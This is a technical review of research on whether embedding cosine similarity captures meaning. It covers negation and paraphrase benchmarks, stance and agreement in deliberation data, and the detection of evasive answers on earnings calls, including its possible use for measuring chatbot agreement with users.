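Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs and one of them is a sentence with its negation. The human raters rank this pair least similar and the encoder ranks it most similar, but they agree on the order of the other 99. The negated pair has a rank difference of 99, and every other pair moves by one place, so the squared differences add up to 9,900 and ρ is 0.94. The encoder has made the largest possible error on the one pair that tests negation, yet it scores higher than good encoders usually do. With 1,000 pairs, the same error would leave ρ at 0.994.

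Chiang and colleagues, who built the HEROS test set, object more broadly that a correlation measures how closely the cosines follow the ratings, but not which sentence pairs the encoder treats as similar. Some of the encoders they tested had average STS scores within 0.2 points of each other but behaved very differently on HEROS.

They also measured how much the paired sentences in each benchmark overlap, using ROUGE-1, which combines the shares of each sentence's words that also occur in the other. In the tax example from the beginning, sentences of seven and eight words share seven words, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 7 / (7 + 8), or 93 on a scale of 100. HEROS averages 92.9, while the two standard benchmarks are much lower, at 55.8 for STS-b and 61.2 for SICK-R. Edit distance, the amount of change needed to turn one sentence into the other relative to length, shows the same difference, at 0.54 and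 0.53 for the standard benchmarks and 0.10 for HEROS. A benchmark that averages 55.8 can still include some pairs with high overlap, but it needs a good number of high-overlap pairs with opposite meanings before errors on them noticeably affect a correlation over all pairs.

The rating scale is also a problem because it has no defined place for contradictions. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that the scale runs from "on different topics" to complete equivalence, with shared topics and shared details in between. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share a topic and every detail but one, so a conscientious rater could put them well above the middle. An encoder could then match the ratings closely and still be useless for telling agreement from disagreement.

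### The same benchmark with negations added

Cao used a sentence pair from STS-b to show what the benchmark leaves out. People rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. Cao compared the first sentence with the second and with its own negation. With the encoder gte-base-en-v1.5, the cosine similarity was 0.82 for the second sentence and 0.94 for the negation. Eight of the nine encoders in this example placed the negation closer, and one gave both the same score.

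In the full experiment, a software tool negated the first sentence of every pair. When people had rated the two original sentences as roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8), the eight general-purpose encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence in 51.57 percent of cases on average. When the rating was above 0.8, they still did so in almost a quarter of cases.

Cao also ran a harder test, SemAntoNeg, which combines negations with antonyms. The encoder has to pick the one paraphrase among three candidates. For "The tax is harmful", the candidates might be "The tax is not harmless", "The tax is not harmful" and "The tax is harmless". Only the first is right, and it has the fewest words in common with the original. An encoder that had only learned to place sentences with "not" far from the original would also fail, because the correct answer contains "not".

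| Encoder | Correlation with STS-b ratings (×100) | Places paraphrase above negation (%) | SemAntoNeg accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 86.37 | 71.45 | 31.32 |
| all-roberta-large-v1 | 86.82 | 73.82 | 35.32 |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 87.29 | 79.27 | 47.12 |
| e5-base-v2 | 86.63 | 72.55 | 54.60 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 87.72 | 79.82 | 64.68 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 88.57 | 83.64 | 65.80 |
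| multilingual-e5 | 85.26 | 76.36 | 68.87 |

The first two rows are the older encoders, which Cao calls contextual. Their correlation with the STS-b ratings averages 86.60, almost the same as the 86.63 average for the eight newer general-purpose encoders. On SemAntoNeg, where chance is 33.33 percent, the older pair averages 33.32 percent and the newer group averages 58.64 percent. Multilingual-e5 has the best SemAntoNeg score of the ten encoders but the second-lowest correlation with STS-b.

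Cao says the older encoders score at chance because they tend to choose the candidate with the most shared words. That can't be quite right if the items resemble the tax example, since always choosing the greatest overlap would give a score near zero. A chance-level score fits better with an encoder that responds to a mixture of overlap, antonyms and other things that doesn't help it choose correctly.

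### Changing one part of the meaning

Adding "not" is only one way to change what a sentence claims. To control the change exactly, *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) edits a graph of the sentence's meaning instead of its words. The software parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change in the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. The change can negate a statement, swap two roles, put in an antonym, replace a word with a more general one ("snake" with "animal"), or delete a detail. The test keeps only sentences that an NLI model labels as contradictions with more than 90 percent confidence. Two human annotators looked at 200 samples and agreed that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100 percent of them.

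Each test item is a triplet of a sentence s, a paraphrase p and the altered sentence f, which the researchers call a foil. The encoder passes if

cos(s, p) > cos(s, f)

Li and colleagues tested 29 encoders on two sets of triplets. The first set started from PAWS paraphrases, which share most of their words (an average word-count similarity of 0.9), and the second from paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which share far fewer (0.4). Each encoder's combined score averaged its triplet accuracy with a measure of how well its cosines separated paraphrases from foils. On the PAWS set, 20 of the 29 encoders scored above 0.9, but on the ChatGPT set only one scored above 0.8. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, had the highest score on the PAWS set, 0.97, but scored only 0.54 on the ChatGPT set. The foils came from the same kinds of edit in both sets. The sets differed most in how much the correct answer had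 been reworded, and that difference alone seems to have been enough to make the ChatGPT set much harder.

The best encoder was sentence-t5-large, which scored 0.87. Encoders erred most often on antonyms (31 percent of cases), followed by negations (29 percent) and swapped roles (21 percent). They erred on more general words in only 9 percent of cases. The ranking of encoders agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.54) with their ranking on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which combines STS with search, classification and other tasks. The best small encoder on MTEB in October 2024, cde-small-v1, ranked in the bottom half.

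*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more than 275 languages by keeping the foils in English and taking the anchor from another language. For example, a Romansh sentence that means "The doctor believes the treatment works" should be closer to its English translation than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". Since the anchor usually shares few words with either English sentence, the foil gains little from overlap. Failure on this test therefore mostly reflects an encoder's inability to register the change in meaning, rather than the effect of shared words.

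No encoder passed every triplet. Negation was consistently the easiest change to detect, while swapped roles, antonyms and more general words were harder. This is nearly the reverse of the English-only result for negation. The difference may be because word overlap raises similarity scores most for negated English foils, which keep almost all of the anchor's words, and this advantage disappears when the anchor is in another language. This is only a guess, since the two studies also tested different encoders and filtered their foils differently.

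ALEE's result on length is more worrying for anyone who embeds chatbot replies. Accuracy fell by about 15 to 16 percent from single sentences to paragraphs, where the foil differed from the original in only one sentence. Chatbot replies often run to several paragraphs, and the sentence that states a position may be one of twenty.

### Keeping the meaning and changing the words

A score that tracks meaning should also stay the same when only the wording changes. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) tested this by having a language model paraphrase the texts of existing benchmarks and then rerunning the benchmarks. The procedure was repeated six times with different paraphrases. On nine English STS datasets, five encoders lost 3.9 points on average. The strongest, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fell from 84.90 to 79.87, and all-mpnet-base-v2 fell from 80.35 to 75.39.

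The losses varied widely between datasets. Scores fell by an average of 10.5 points on STS12 but rose slightly on STS22, whose texts have about 461 words each. Frank and Afli suspect that a single replaced word carries too much weight in short sentences, and that high scores on the original benchmarks may partly reflect "shortcuts in token space".

Some of the drop in correlation could be legitimate, because the paraphrases were not perfect. Language models rated their similarity at 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5 on average, and nobody checked the English ones by hand. If a paraphrase changes the meaning a little, the original human rating no longer quite fits, and the correlation should fall.

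*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026), the successor benchmark, addresses part of this objection. It uses eight transformations, including paraphrase, style changes, summary, expansion and translation, and its human validation consists of 4,800 ratings. Eleven encoders lost an average of 8.4 points on English datasets, or 4.6 points without translation, which is an unfair demand on an encoder built only for English. NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth in the ranking.

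For a sample of rewritten texts, Frank and Afli compared people's ratings of how well each rewrite kept the original's meaning with the cosine distance between the two versions. For most transformations, the rank correlation was only about −0.2. People gave most of the rewrites good ratings, and this limited variation makes a correlation harder to detect. Even so, rewrites that people judged faithful were often a considerable distance from the originals in the embedding space.

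Annotators rated sentence pairs from STS-b before and after three of the transformations. The ratings changed by an average of 0.4 to 0.65 points on the five-point scale and were slightly lower afterwards. The transformations therefore changed the meaning of the pairs somewhat, so the 4.6-point drop is best taken as an upper estimate of the effect of rewording alone.

### When wording points the wrong way

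Search benchmarks allow a more direct test, because they show which texts ranked above the correct one. *Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) used 500 disguised versions of competition mathematics problems as queries, and the encoder had to find each original among 117,088 problems. For each query, the benchmark also contained decoys that looked like the query but required different mathematics.

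When the queries were lightly disguised, Google's gemini-embedding-001 ranked the right problem first for 12.2 percent of them and Qwen3-Embedding-8B for 8.6 percent. When they were heavily disguised, both scored 0.0 percent, though Google's encoder still ranked the right problem in the top ten for 55.4 percent. In 95.2 to 99.8 percent of the failures, depending on the encoder and the disguise, the top-ranked text had more surface similarity to the query than the correct one did. In one case, a problem identical to the query except for a reversed inequality sign had a cosine similarity of 0.860 to it, while the true equivalent, with renamed variables, had 0.821.

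This benchmark deliberately includes decoys, so a failure rate of 100 percent tells us little about ordinary use. Rashid and Kellis therefore ran a second test without planted decoys, using 336 records of a software agent doing household tasks in a simulated home, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Given a task, the encoder had to find a record of the same kind of task. When the record could involve any object, the two large encoders ranked a correct record first about 75 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. When the record had to involve a different object and a different destination, the large encoders succeeded 11.0 and 8.5 percent of the time and the small encoder MiniLM-L6-v2 succeeded 6.8 percent of the time, all below the 14.1 percent expected by chance.

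Scores below chance suggest that object names caused the wrong records to rank at the top. But the numbers are small, since 11.0 percent of 118 queries is 13 correct answers and chance would give about 17.

Rashid and Kellis then re-sorted the top ten results with a crude formula based only on shared words, spelling and length. This made the ranking worse in the lightly disguised mathematics test. The same formula improved the ranking in the household tasks, closing 26 to 36 percent of the gap between how often a correct record came first and how often one was in the top ten. The benchmark's makers had deliberately removed shared words from the right answers in the mathematics test, whereas in the household test the remaining shared words, especially verbs, were a fair clue to the type of task.

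A good score on a "semantic" benchmark can depend on how its texts were worded, just as a similarity score can look sound on conversations in which people who agree also use similar words.

### What stronger encoders have changed

Encoders have clearly become better at recognizing reversed meanings. On SemAntoNeg, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, an encoder built from a language model with seven billion parameters, scored 81.78 percent. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 55.03 percent, and the larger version also did better in Cao's other model families. But a larger model doesn't guarantee a high score. SFR-Embedding-2_R, also built from a seven-billion-parameter language model, scored only 58.52 percent, about the average of the much smaller general-purpose encoders. Michail and colleagues likewise found that larger encoders built from language models did no better on ALEE than smaller ones.

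The evidence that larger encoders help is weaker for rewording. In the 2025 paraphrase test, the Qwen3 encoder with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.2 points and the one with 8 billion lost 5.0. The larger encoder was still better, but its score on reworded texts (79.87) was below the smaller one's score on the originals (81.42). Frank and Afli repeated the comparison in 2026 with 14 encoders from three families, and the gap between original and transformed texts stayed around five points at most sizes. Larger encoders were mainly better at handling translations.

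A study of Classical Arabic poetry, however, offers some evidence that better encoders depend less on shared words. Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *What the Query Remembers*, compared nine encoders with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. They replaced the verses in the search index with prose explanations of them. For each query, they recorded how much this changed the number of shared words and the success of the search. The correlation between the two changes indicates how much a system depends on wording. On the *Diwan* collection, it was 0.61 for BM25, 0.37 for LaBSE and 0.17 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest encoder in the study. Across the nine encoders, the better ones tended to have lower correlations (ρ = −0.73, p = .025).

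That is the pattern one would hope for if encoders were learning to rely less on shared words. But nine encoders is a small sample, and the pattern did not appear in the second collection, *Fann or Flop* (p > .5). The queries may explain the difference. The *Diwan* queries described what a poem was about and hardly quoted it, while about a third of the *Fann or Flop* queries repeated at least three consecutive words of the poem.

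Zouak and colleagues used these quoting queries in a second experiment, for which one of them rewrote the quoted words in 79 queries by hand, keeping the length and what the searcher wanted to find. BM25 had placed the right poem in its top five results for every original query, but did so for 64.6 percent of the rewritten ones. Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 86.1 to 67.1 percent. The encoder depended less on the quotation than BM25, which only matches words, but its success rate still fell by more than a fifth when only the wording changed.

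## Does similarity between prompt and response measure agreement?

Existing measurements suggest that embedding similarity measures agreement only weakly. People who write down an opinion and then vote on other people's statements approve somewhat more often of statements whose embeddings are close to their own. But several widely used encoders place a person's statement closer to one that keeps its wording and reverses its stance than to a reworded statement with the same stance. Both findings come from comparing people's statements with other statements. No published study seems to have checked the cosine similarity between prompts and chatbot replies against human judgments of agreement.

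### Rebuttals that score high, endorsements that score low

In the tax example, the reply that contradicted the user repeated every word of the user's sentence, and the reply that agreed shared no words with it. Real replies can easily follow the same pattern. A careful rebuttal often restates the claim so the reader knows what the writer is rejecting, while someone who agrees can just write "You're right."

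Stance researchers encountered this problem before chatbot evaluators did. In *TATA*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) built a system that detects whether a passage is for or against something. They took a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more from all-mpnet-base-v2 as a sign that two news passages were about the same topic, and trained separate embeddings for stance. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) reported that sentence encoders group texts well by topic but struggle to separate opposing views on the same topic.

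*NLP-Driven Approaches to Measuring Online Polarization and Radicalization* (Ghafouri, 2024), a thesis that includes the same work, contains a real example of high-scoring rebuttals. Ghafouri used all-mpnet-base-v2 to search 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress for the ones closest to "Abortion is healthcare." Four of the five top matches in the thesis reject that claim, including "In case anyone forgot – abortion is NOT healthcare."

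The full results look better than the top five. Of the 129 tweets with a cosine of at least 0.70, 98 (76 percent) shared the query's stance. For "Abortion is murder", with a threshold of 0.60, 95 of 141 tweets (67 percent) shared its stance. Republicans wrote only about 37 percent of the collection, so the second search probably picked up something related to stance. That could be vocabulary, since mostly one side of the abortion debate uses the word "murder".

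Embedding similarity fails on short endorsements for a partly different reason. When preparing training data for a new encoder, Ghafouri worried about pairs such as "Abortion is murder" and "I disagree". The second text takes no position on abortion unless the reader knows what it answers. An encoder processes each text separately, so "I agree" gets the same embedding whatever it replies to. Removing the effect of wording would not fix this, because those two words alone express no view about abortion or taxes.

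### Votes on other people's statements

The most thorough test so far comes from online deliberation. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write opinions in their own words and vote on each other's. A platform could use embeddings to group like-minded people, or to predict how someone would vote on a statement they have not seen. For that to work, the more a person agrees with a text, the closer its embedding should be to the embedding of what that person wrote. Blair and colleagues call this preferential similarity and tested whether ordinary encoders have it.

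The study used 11 datasets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements, on subjects including abortion, campus protests, Brexit and the minimum wage in Seattle. In every comparison, the anchor is a text the participant wrote, and the other texts are statements the participant voted on or rated.

For the eight datasets with agree/disagree votes, Blair and colleagues computed the cosine between each anchor and every statement its author had voted on. They sorted these pairs into five equal groups by similarity and calculated the approval rate in each. Approval rose steadily from the least similar fifth to the most similar, by a total of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points for all four encoders. On its own, this result would suggest that embedding similarity measures agreement, though imprecisely.

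A second test asks for a choice. Each triplet (a, p, n) contains an anchor a, a statement p that the participant preferred, and a statement n that the participant liked less. The encoder is correct if

cos(a, p) > cos(a, n)

Averaged over the 11 datasets, the four encoders were right in 57.8 to 65.2 percent of the triplets, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a larger comparison of 25 encoders, the averages ranged from 52.7 to 65.2 percent. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large averaged 62.9 percent, and voyage-4-large, a commercial encoder from January 2026, averaged 60.5. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6 averaged 55.7.

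These averages cover a wide range of results. Sentence-T5-XL, the best of the 25, got 81.1 percent right on one of the abortion surveys but only 55.5 percent on a Canadian discussion of electoral reform. Perhaps the two sides of the abortion debate differ more in vocabulary than people who disagree about voting systems. Four of the Polis conversations had only 11 to 19 participants, but each counts as much in the average as a survey of nearly 300 people.

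Three of the surveys recorded ratings from 0 to 6 instead of votes, so the cosine can be compared directly with the strength of agreement. Blair and colleagues averaged the embeddings of everything a participant had written, except their comment on the statement in question. The rank correlations between cosine and rating were 0.44 and 0.42 for the two abortion surveys and 0.25 for a survey about chatbot personalization. These results used sentence-T5-XL, so a typical encoder might do worse.

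Blair and colleagues point out that they mainly tested how well an encoder ranks statements for one participant, not whether a given distance means the same amount of agreement everywhere. An evaluator who counts every reply above a fixed cosine similarity as agreement also needs distances to have that consistent meaning.

### Splitting the margin

The margin is cos(a, p) − cos(a, n). Blair and colleagues split it into two parts to show how an encoder can order statements correctly for the wrong reason.

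Write ψ(x) for the embedding of a text x, and suppose that every embedding has length 1. The cosine of two texts is then simply the dot product of their embeddings. Now suppose that for a given topic, a small set of directions in the embedding space carries people's stances and values. Blair and colleagues call this set the preference subspace, S. As in the formula from *The Proxy Presumption*, every embedding then has two parts: ψ_S(x), which lies in S, and ψ_⊥(x), which holds wording, style and everything else. The two parts are at right angles, so the cosine becomes

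cos(a, x) = ψ_S(a) · ψ_S(x) + ψ_⊥(a) · ψ_⊥(x)

Writing this out for p and for n and subtracting gives

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

Δ_S = ψ_S(a) · (ψ_S(p) − ψ_S(n))

Δ_T = ψ_⊥(a) · (ψ_⊥(p) − ψ_⊥(n))

The preference part Δ_S is positive when p's stance fits the anchor's better than n's does. The nuisance part Δ_T is positive when p is closer than n to the anchor in wording, style and the like. Cosine similarity adds the two with equal weight. If they have opposite signs, the one larger in magnitude determines which text has the higher cosine similarity to the anchor.

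To say what the margin ought to be, Blair and colleagues borrow a model from political science in which each person has an ideal point and likes a statement less the further it lies from that point. The utility U of a statement x, meaning how much the person likes it, is

U(x) = −‖ψ_S(a) − ψ_S(x)‖²

Expanding the square for p and n and subtracting gives

U(p) − U(n) = 2Δ_S + ‖ψ_S(n)‖² − ‖ψ_S(p)‖²

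The cosine margin contains Δ_T, which does not appear in this formula. The margin also lacks the formula's last two terms, which depend on how strongly each statement expresses a stance.

The missing terms matter when two statements are on the same side. Suppose stance is a single direction from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favor), and a user is at 0.3. A mild statement is also at 0.3, and a fervent one is at 0.9. Their dot products with the user's stance are 0.09 and 0.27, so the stance part of the cosine is higher for the fervent statement. But their utilities are 0 and −0.36, so utility is higher for the mild one. With wording held equal, a chatbot reply that exaggerates a user's tentative opinion could therefore score higher than a reply that simply shares it.

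### One triplet in detail

Blair and colleagues illustrate the problem with an anchor that begins "It should be legal" and goes on to argue that religion has no place in politics in a free society. They compare it with two rewritten versions:

- The distractor has the opposite stance in almost the same words. It changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place".
- The match keeps the stance and changes the words: "To ensure true freedom, it's crucial that legislation remains secular, without religious influence."

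The anchor and the distractor share 14 of their 18 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.78. The anchor and the match share only 1 of their 28, the word "to", for a similarity of 0.04. With Sentence-T5-XL embeddings, the anchor has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the distractor and 0.82 with the match. The margin is therefore 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05, so the distractor is closer to the anchor than the match is, even though it contradicts the anchor.

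If the stance part favors the match at all, Δ_S is positive, so Δ_T must be below −0.05 to produce this total. The two cosines do not determine the parts any further. Δ_S could be 0.10 and Δ_T −0.15, which would mean that the embeddings clearly reflect the reversal but the shared wording outweighs it. Or Δ_S could be 0.01 and Δ_T −0.06, which would mean that the embeddings barely reflect the reversal. They do seem to contain some information about it, because a simple projection of the same embeddings, which Blair and colleagues fitted to participants' votes, orders this triplet correctly.

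The example also shows that the encoder responds to more than shared words, since a text that shares only one word with the anchor still scores 0.82. A strict reader might say the match only partly agrees with the anchor, because it keeps the argument about religion but never says that the thing in question should be legal. Even that reader would put the match closer to the anchor than the distractor, which reverses both of the anchor's sentences.

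### Hard triplets

To test more than a single example, Blair and colleagues built 875 hard triplets. Each consists of an anchor text, a text that takes the same stance in different words, and a text that takes the opposite stance in much the same words. They gave GPT-4o texts by real participants, up to 100 from each of the 11 datasets, and asked for two rewrites of each. The first had to reverse the stance with as much word overlap as possible. The second had to keep the stance and values but change the vocabulary, framing and sentence structure.

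| Encoder | Natural triplets, % correct | Hard triplets, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 6.3 |

All-mpnet-base-v2 and BGE-large place the opposing statement closer more than 90 percent of the time. Careless rewriting by GPT-4o is unlikely to explain this, because random stance errors in the rewrites would pull accuracy toward 50 percent, not toward zero.

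The same encoder can do better than chance on natural triplets and far worse than chance on hard ones, because wording and stance are related differently in the two sets. Suppose that stance always adds 0.03 to the margin, while wording adds either 0.10 or −0.10. Wording then determines the result of every comparison. If people who agree choose similar words slightly more often than not, wording might favor the preferred statement in 58 of 100 natural triplets, and the encoder would get 58 percent right. In hard triplets, wording always favors the wrong text, so every margin is 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.07 and the accuracy is zero.

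Sentence-T5-XL's score of 48.3 percent is numerically near chance, as Blair and colleagues say. But an encoder that responded only to wording would score close to zero here, so stance must have outweighed wording in almost half of the texts, even though the set was built to prevent that. The score is poor for measuring agreement but much better than 6.3 percent. An evaluator who has to use cosines therefore gains a good deal from choosing the encoder carefully.

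### What the fall in accuracy proves

The hard triplets are not enough to establish Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the signal in the natural data comes "almost entirely" from the nuisance part. The same results could come from an encoder for which the natural statements differ very little in how closely their wording resembles the anchor's. Δ_T would then be near zero, and a noisy but real stance part could get 58 percent of the triplets right by itself. The rewriting instructions would create a wording gap much larger than any in the natural data, so accuracy would collapse just as before, even though all of the natural signal came from stance.

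The collapse shows that wording can outweigh stance when the wording gap is as large as GPT-4o could make it. It doesn't show how much wording contributed to the natural results, where the gaps were probably smaller. When Blair and colleagues retrained the encoders to give wording less weight, accuracy on the natural triplets rose slightly. This suggests a larger role for stance, because the rise would be surprising if wording had supplied nearly all of the useful signal.

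Blair and colleagues had to generate the hard triplets because they think such conflicts between wording and stance are rare in natural deliberation data. The 8.2 percent accuracy of all-mpnet-base-v2 on these triplets is therefore not an estimate of how often it judges agreement correctly in ordinary use.

Disagreements that repeat the other person's wording may be more common in chatbot conversations than on Polis. A person on Polis who opposes a higher minimum wage writes a new comment and has no particular reason to copy a supporter's sentence, whereas a chatbot that disagrees with its user is answering that user's sentence and may well begin by repeating it.

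### From statements to replies

We can only infer that these results apply to prompts and replies, and agreement is probably harder to measure in chatbot data. Part of the signal in the deliberation data may arise because people who share a view also share a vocabulary. In a chatbot evaluation, one model writes all the replies, in much the same style whether it agrees or not. Replies also tend to be longer than Polis comments, so the sentence that takes a position contributes less to the embedding.

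The cosine would still separate endorsements from rebuttals quite well if a model restated the user's view mostly when endorsing it, because echoing and agreement would then rise together. But that would depend on the model's habits, so two models that agree with users equally often could get different scores if only one paraphrases the user before answering.

Claims and replies on Kialo, a debate site where users post a claim and others attach arguments for or against it, may be the nearest natural equivalent to prompts and responses. Ghafouri used 5,631 Kialo discussions with 430,034 arguments, set aside about a tenth of the discussions for testing, and compared the cosines of agreeing and opposing pairs in that test set. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the two distributions were almost identical. Their KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.004. If both sets of scores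 followed bell curves of equal width, a random agreeing pair would have a higher cosine than a random opposing pair only 52 to 53 percent of the time.

A high score on Kialo was evidence of almost nothing, whereas in the hard triplets it was evidence of disagreement. Both supporting and opposing arguments respond to the claim and bring in new considerations, so there is no obvious reason for one kind to share more words with the claim than the other. NV-Embed-v1, a 29-gigabyte encoder that led the MTEB ranking at the time, also separated the two kinds of pairs poorly.

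The Kialo test also has weaknesses. About 63 percent of the pairs in the collection consist of two arguments under the same claim, rather than a claim and an argument about it. Ghafouri also pooled the scores from all topics. A claim with very specific vocabulary will tend to have high cosines with arguments on both sides, and such differences between topics could hide slightly higher scores for supporting arguments within each topic. The triplets avoid this problem because they compare two statements against the same anchor.

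Ghafouri found a much better result for the same encoder on SemEval-2014, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for entailment and contradiction. Without extra training, the divergence between the two kinds of pairs was 3.5. Ghafouri suggests that the contradictions in SemEval are less subtle than those on Kialo. An evaluator who validated a cosine score on SemEval pairs and then applied it to arguments would have been badly misled.

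Telling the encoder which side to look for doesn't solve the problem either. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed Qwen3-Embedding-8B to find arguments on one side of a claim, but 39.7 percent of what it retrieved was on the right topic and the wrong side.

### Evidence from model outputs

For model-generated text, the closest thing to a test is a remark in *Robusto-2* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and vision-language models on questions about driving. *Robusto-2* replaced embedding similarity with an LLM judge because a low cosine similarity could mean either that two answers made opposite claims or that they were about different things. The judge first decides whether two answers are comparable, and only then whether they agree.

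In the hard triplets, by contrast, opposite claims had high cosines. The difference probably comes from how the texts were written. GPT-4o produced its reversals by editing the original sentence, while two independent answers to a question about a street scene can disagree without sharing much vocabulary. Opposing texts can therefore score high or low depending on their wording, so neither a high nor a low cosine identifies disagreement. *Robusto-2* also compares answers with each other, not a reply with its prompt.

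Most recent studies of sycophancy don't use embeddings to measure it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures whether a reply offers more considerations for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Cosine similarity might miss this difference, because a reply with four arguments for the user's plan and one against it could use nearly the same vocabulary as a reply with one for and four against.

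Agreement is also only part of sycophancy. A model may endorse a claim because the claim is true, so a test for sycophancy has to compare replies to users who hold different views, even if it measures agreement perfectly.

A direct test of whether prompt-response similarity measures agreement would take little new work, because suitable labels already exist. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people independently labeled each of 300 model responses to check an LLM judge. They marked whether the response suggested the user had done something wrong, which is close to whether it took the user's side. The judge matched the majority label 81.5 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 75.2 percent of the time on average. Anyone with the prompts, responses and labels could compute the 300 cosine similarities in minutes and check whether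 responses that sided with the user scored higher than the rest.

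## Does similarity between question and answer measure evasion?

Prompt-response similarity has better support as a measure of evasion than of any other behavior. In several studies, real answers that people judged evasive tended to have lower cosine similarity to their questions. But the score mostly detects off-topic answers. It is poor at separating full answers from partial ones, and a speaker who repeats the question can score high without answering it. Nearly all of the evidence comes from company executives and politicians, not language models.

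Evasion should be easier to measure than agreement. An encoder that can't tell "yes" from "no" is useless for measuring agreement, but that confusion doesn't matter for measuring evasion, because both replies are answers.

### Human ratings of executives' answers

On an earnings call, a company's executives present the latest results and then take questions from financial analysts. *The Language of Evasion* (2026), a study from the University of Limerick and the data company S&P Global, embedded the questions and answers and treated high similarity as a sign of a direct answer. Human raters judged 1,642 of the pairs and rated 67 percent of the low-similarity answers as evasive, compared with 22 percent of the high-similarity ones.

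If the two groups were equally large, labeling every low-similarity answer evasive and every high-similarity answer direct would be correct about 72 percent of the time. A third of the answers labeled evasive would be direct.

The correlation between similarity and the ratings was 0.36, so similarity accounts for about 13 percent of the variance in the ratings. Some of the remaining variance is disagreement among raters, which no measure could predict. A measure with a correlation of this size can still be useful for comparing averages over many answers, provided that its errors are unrelated to who is speaking. If one executive habitually restates questions and another doesn't, averaging won't remove the resulting difference in their similarity scores.

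*A premium for candor*, Tegin's news report on the study, describes one of the low-scoring question-answer pairs. An analyst asked LanzaTech, which turns carbon emissions into fuels and chemicals, a technical question about its products and microorganisms. Management replied with a passage about the circular economy and the size of the market, and the similarity was 0.248. Embedding similarity should detect this kind of evasion, because the answer changes both the topic and the vocabulary.

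The study also found that companies with high-similarity answers earned investors an extra 3.9 percent a year. This is weak evidence that the score measures evasion, because companies with good news may get easier questions. *To Detect Evasive CEOs, Use AI*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an earlier machine measure of evasiveness that helped predict lower earnings but not stock returns. S&P Global's earlier report, *Questioning the Answers* (2025), called a similar embedding score "on-topic alignment", a name that does not imply a motive and is closer to what encoders learn.

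### Full evasions and partial ones

In *Detecting Evasive Answers in Financial Q&A*, Al Nuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2025) sorted about 4,600 question-answer pairs from 521 earnings calls into three groups: 3,230 direct answers, 1,261 intermediate ones and 135 fully evasive ones. They then used the AUC to measure how well different scores separate the direct answers from the fully evasive ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen direct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen fully evasive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

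Cosine similarity had an AUC of about 0.79, compared with 0.68 for Jaccard similarity. With only 135 fully evasive answers, the first figure could easily be off by 0.05 in either direction, but the embedding seems to detect something that a count of shared words misses. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an encoder also beat Jaccard similarity, by 6 percentage points, at finding the sentence with the answer to each of 300 real questions about encyclopedia paragraphs. Most of the competing sentences came from unrelated paragraphs, though, so this was largely a test of recognizing the topic.

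The intermediate answers are a bigger problem because their median cosine was 0.85, the same as for direct answers, while the median for fully evasive answers was 0.80. In one example, an analyst asks what explains a decline in margins, and the executive mentions "several interacting macroeconomic factors", including supply chains and input costs. The reply stays on the subject but commits to very little. Intermediate answers make up 90 percent of the answers that Al Nuaimi and colleagues count as evasive, so the cosine works best on the other 10 percent, the fully evasive answers.

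Because fully evasive answers are rare, it is also hard to flag them individually. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.79, a threshold that catches half of the fully evasive answers would also flag about 13 percent of the direct ones. It would flag 68 fully evasive answers and roughly 410 direct ones, so about six out of seven would be false alarms, before counting the intermediate answers.

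The labels are not very reliable. Human and language-model annotators agreed 60 percent of the time, but they would have agreed 56 percent of the time if both had assigned the three labels at random in the proportions above, because most answers are direct. The paper doesn't specify which level of its labeling scheme the 60 percent refers to. Random labeling errors would mix the groups and make the cosine look like a worse measure of evasion than it is. But if the language model judged evasiveness partly by whether an answer kept to the question's topic, the errors would make the cosine look better than it is.

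### The length of the answer

Al Nuaimi and colleagues also labeled the tactic behind each evasive answer. These are the averages for the six most common tactics:

| Tactic | Word overlap with the question | Answer length | Answer length divided by question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda shifting | 0.47 | 346 | 7.53 |
| Partial answer | 0.41 | 206 | 3.38 |
| Challenging the premise | 0.39 | 201 | 3.12 |
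| Acknowledging without answering | 0.33 | 111 | 1.84 |
| Claiming ignorance | 0.32 | 78 | 1.81 |
| Refusal | 0.29 | 73 | 2.06 |

Word overlap between question and answer is highest when an executive shifts the agenda by answering a different question, and lowest when the executive openly refuses to answer. An evaluator who treated overlap as responsiveness would therefore rate refusals as more evasive than changes of subject.

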